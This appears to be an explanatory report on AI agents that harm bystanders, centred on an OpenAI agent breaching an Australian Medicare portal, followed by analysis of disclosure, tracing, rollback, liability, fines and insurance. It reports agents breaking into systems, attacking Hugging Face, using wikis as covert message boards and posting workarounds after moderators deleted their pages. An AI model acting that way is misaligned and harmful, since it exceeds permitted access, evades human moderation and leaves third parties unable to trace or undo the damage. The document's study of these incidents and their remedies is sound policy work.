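| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
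| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts a review's 18 recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. It found the breach only by searching old records, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach.

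The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. OpenAI prefers to use security inboxes when it tells other organisations about flaws in their software (*Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*), which is sensible when nobody has used the flaw. Here OpenAI's own agent had already used it, and a busy official could easily have mistaken the message for an ordinary tip. Kwon told the hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, and that this was "not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

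Services Australia was slow too. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before staff began to check the flaw. Once they confirmed it, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. That may have been prudent while the investigation continued, but it meant both the operator and the service had reasons to keep quiet, and the portal's users were among the last to hear.

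By then there was probably no agent left to stop, since OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access. But the flaw had stayed open for 88 days to anyone else who found it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a known flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if 10 hours is too pessimistic, waiting a month to report a flaw is dangerous.

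OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Services Australia could delete the test file, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of the internal files to OpenAI or check for itself whether copies remained on OpenAI's computers. Its staff could only search their own logs for signs that the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

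The researchers and academics who used the portal also lost access to it. The government will not switch it back on and is moving its public data to another site, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale*. The loss may be small because the portal was an old system.

OpenAI says it has improved its response. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had let the company report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

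### Why bystanders often cannot tell

Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If an agency with its own security team can miss a breach, an ordinary bystander has little chance of noticing one.

A bystander usually sees a result that could have several causes. Suppose 1,000 members of a gym chain find a booking missing in one year. In 950 cases the member forgot to confirm it or a payment failed, and in the other 50 a stranger's agent removed it. All 1,000 see the same empty screen. A member who blames an agent is right one time in twenty, so the staff will tend to suspect the member's memory. The gym's logs would show the cause, but members can't read them.

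Some victims see no sign that they were affected. Researchers who traced the activity of OpenAI's agents told Fortune (2026) that the agents had left one person's access key in a publicly readable log at Vanderbilt University. The key's owner would have had no reason to look there.

Small losses also go unreported because finding the cause takes more effort than the loss is worth. Not reporting is reasonable for each person, but it lets an agent that takes a little from thousands of people escape notice for longer than one that takes a lot from one person.

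### More than 100 other organisations

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That number doesn't measure how much harm the activity did. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe case the company had found.

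OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, 90 days would cost at least $45 million. Few operators could afford such a search, so most will need to notice breaches as they happen.

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. A monitoring tool warned OpenAI about its agents on 27 June, before they reached Hugging Face, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

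Some of those affected were volunteers who run wikis, websites that visitors can edit. OpenAI's agents used several wikis as message boards. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators of DseWiki, a German site, began deleting the agents' pages in June, but one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and researchers took this to mean that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. If the researchers are right, only OpenAI could stop the agents, and deleting pages before it did so was largely wasted effort.

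Agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. The teacher might be able to undo them in an evening, but has to find them first. The Wikimedia Foundation helped its own volunteers find such edits by publishing a list of those it believes came from OpenAI's agents. None of the listed edits was on a page that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

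OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks, but acknowledged it publicly only on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026)). That claim has some merit. OpenAI has signed a European code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for cases such as serious harm to property. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that these deadlines don't cover an event like this one. Reports under the code also go to regulators, so even a report filed on time may not reach a wiki's moderators.

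The lack of a standard doesn't explain the silence towards the moderators, though. OpenAI needed no standard to send them an email.

### Tools for tracing and reporting

Chan and colleagues propose several tools that would help after a breach. Some of them exist in part.

| Tool | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person | Account logins and banks' identity checks | Many accounts lead only to a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system |
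| Agent IDs, which identify one running copy of an agent | Signed web requests, which usually identify only the operator | An ID for each copy that other organisations recognise |
| Incident reporting | Public databases and organisations' security inboxes | A way for a bystander to reach the operator of an unknown agent |
| Rollback, which voids or undoes an agent's actions | Page histories, backups and card refunds | A way to undo an action that affects several organisations |

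Giving each running copy of an agent its own ID could save the most time. If each request carried that ID, a service could quote it in a complaint, and the operator could look up a single run instead of searching billions. Chan and colleagues note that such IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that labels attached to content can be removed.

The public databases are useful for research but do little for victims, and they cannot list a breach that nobody has noticed. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports into harms that have happened and hazards that might cause harm. The monitor classed a warning by OpenAI's chief executive about his company's agent as a hazard because no one had yet come to harm (OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025)).

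According to Chan and colleagues, rollback tools are immediately useful when an agent malfunctions, even if few organisations adopt them. The paper leaves open when to use them, which is often the harder question because undoing an action can also harm someone.

### Why one side can seldom undo an action

Suppose Marcus's agent deletes Priya's booking for the large room, and an hour later their colleague Lena books the room. Restoring Priya's booking would now take the room from Lena, who did nothing wrong. If somebody had noticed the deletion within that hour, restoring the booking would have harmed no one. The company runs the calendar, so it can at least decide whether Priya or Lena gets the room.

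Undoing an action is harder when it affects another organisation. The agent can send only requests the other organisation accepts, and a service may accept a cancellation without offering any way to reverse it. That seems to be why Andrew's agent could not restore the gym customer it had removed. Forcing a way back in to repair the damage would be a second breach. And if the agent has copied information or sent a message, the other organisation can't undo that by changing its own records.

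Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 that a long database job should be split into separate steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it. If one step reserves a seat, for example, its compensating step cancels the reservation. They called such a job a *saga*. An agent could work the same way by recording how to compensate for each step before taking it.

The method also suggests that an agent should save the steps it can't undo for last. Suppose Marcus's agent is arranging a client event and has to reserve a hall, move six meetings and invite 40 clients. It can cancel the reservation and usually restore the meetings to their original times, but it can't unsend the invitations. If it sends them last, a problem with the hall won't affect anyone outside the company, and nobody will have to apologize to the 40 clients.

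A service that reverses an action without the other party's agreement may have to pay damages. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, let an automated trading program owned by a company called B2C2 sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract, which made completed orders irreversible. B2C2's program followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but any service that expects to undo agents' actions should reserve the right to do so in its terms beforehand.

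### Who is liable

Agency law holds principals responsible for what their agents do with their authority. Employers are also responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. If Marcus's company employed a human assistant who deleted a customer's booking while rearranging Marcus's diary, the company would probably be liable. But an AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't legally be an agent or an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and courts can apply the employment rule only by analogy.

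Under *negligence*, a person pays if they failed to take reasonable care and this caused the loss. The bystander has to prove both, usually from records that the operator holds. Common-law courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and a lost place on a waitlist may not even count as a financial loss.

Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays no matter how careful they were. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, so it would not help somebody who lost a place in a class.

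Legal scholars mostly agree that a person or company should pay for harm an AI agent causes. They disagree more about how far liability rules can control agents. Anat Lior argued in 2020 for holding the people behind AI systems strictly liable, by analogy with employers. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge what they do by objective standards such as reasonable care, which people and companies would be responsible for meeting. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also draws on agency law but has more doubts about the usual remedies, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at enormous speed and scale. Kolt therefore argues that liability needs new technical and legal infrastructure.

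Few decided cases help settle this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer had dealt directly with the airline, so he was not a third party. The same year, an American judge allowed a job applicant's claim to continue on the theory that Workday, whose software screens applicants, was legally the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

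No court appears to have awarded compensation to a bystander for harm caused by an AI agent. A non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In the Medicare case, Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested that claim.

### When an operator will pay for a precaution

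Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a bystander a loss of 1,000 dollars, and its operator can cut that chance to 0.5% with a precaution that costs 8 dollars. The precaution lowers the expected loss by 15 dollars, from 20 to 5, so the operator and the bystander together are 7 dollars better off on average. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested judging negligence by a similar comparison, between the burden of a precaution and the expected harm without it.

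If an $8 precaution prevents $15 in losses, an operator that pays for every loss will buy it. But if victims can trace the agent in only 40% of cases, the precaution saves the operator just 0.4 × $15 = $6, which is less than it costs.

| Rule | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | Does the operator buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every loss traced | 20 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Yes |
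| Strict liability, 40% traced | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | No |
| Negligence, 40% traced | 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | Indifferent |

Under strict liability, the operator buys the precaution only if victims trace more than 8/15, or about 53%, of losses. Under negligence the threshold is only 8/20, or 40%, because a careful operator owes nothing for the losses that still happen. Negligence therefore gives this operator a stronger reason to be careful, if courts can tell whether it took the precaution. But bystanders then bear the remaining 5 dollars of expected loss.

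The example supports Kolt's doubts about relying on liability alone. The law could give bystanders a perfect right to compensation, and this operator would still skip the precaution if most of them couldn't find out whose agent had harmed them.

### Logs and identity

Logs and agent credentials help victims trace losses. If better identification raised the share of losses traced from 40% to 60%, the precaution would save the operator $9 and be worth buying.

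An operator has little reason to provide this evidence voluntarily. If keeping good logs costs 3 dollars and raises the traced share to 90%, an operator under strict liability would buy the precaution and expect to pay 3 + 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 15.50 dollars in total. Without the logs or the precaution, it expects to pay only 8 dollars. The logs are still worth having, because with them the total cost, including bystanders' losses, falls from 20 dollars to 3 + 8 + 5 = 16 dollars.

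The law has to require logs or penalize operators that don't keep them. The European product liability directive partly does this by letting a court presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered. A similar presumption against operators that kept no logs would remove much of the benefit of not keeping them. Logs can also expose bystanders' private data, so operators should delete them after a fixed period unless somebody has made a claim.

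### Fines and reporting

A fine can make up for losses that nobody traces. If each loss is 1,000 dollars and victims trace 40% of them, an operator that pays 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 dollars for each traced loss pays an average of 1,000 dollars per loss. The victim could receive 1,000 dollars of each payment, and the state could take the rest as a fine. The payment rises as the traced share falls, and at 1% it would be 100,000 dollars, which a court might well think unfair for a loss of 1,000.

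Fines can also discourage operators from reporting breaches they discover themselves. If an operator has to pay 2,500 dollars whether it reports a breach or is caught, reporting costs it the full amount, while staying silent carries a 40% chance of paying and so costs 1,000 dollars on average. A better rule would charge an operator that reports promptly only the 1,000 dollars of compensation, and one that conceals a breach more than 2,500.

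An Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting and look at protections for companies that disclose incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also asked officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm their model caused. Because a prompt report doesn't repay the victim, protections for disclosure should reduce a company's fine but not the compensation it owes.

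The Australian government says it will make reporting mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date, and the government does not plan to introduce legislation until 2027.

### Insurance

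Even a traced operator may be unable to pay. If the operator has only 500 dollars, the precaution saves it at most 1.5% of 500, or 7.50 dollars, which is less than the precaution's 8-dollar cost. Compulsory insurance would help because, with every loss traced, a fair premium would be 20 dollars without the precaution and 5 with it, so the operator would take the precaution to get the discount. The insurer must be able to check that the precaution is in place, or it will charge careful and careless operators the same.

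Insurance doesn't solve the tracing problem, because an insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim against its customer. If 40% of losses were traced, the discount would be 6 dollars and the operator would again decline.

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate someone who can show from a service's logs that an agent removed their booking, even if nobody can find out whose agent it was. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless operators the same amount, so it would give no operator a reason to pay for precautions.
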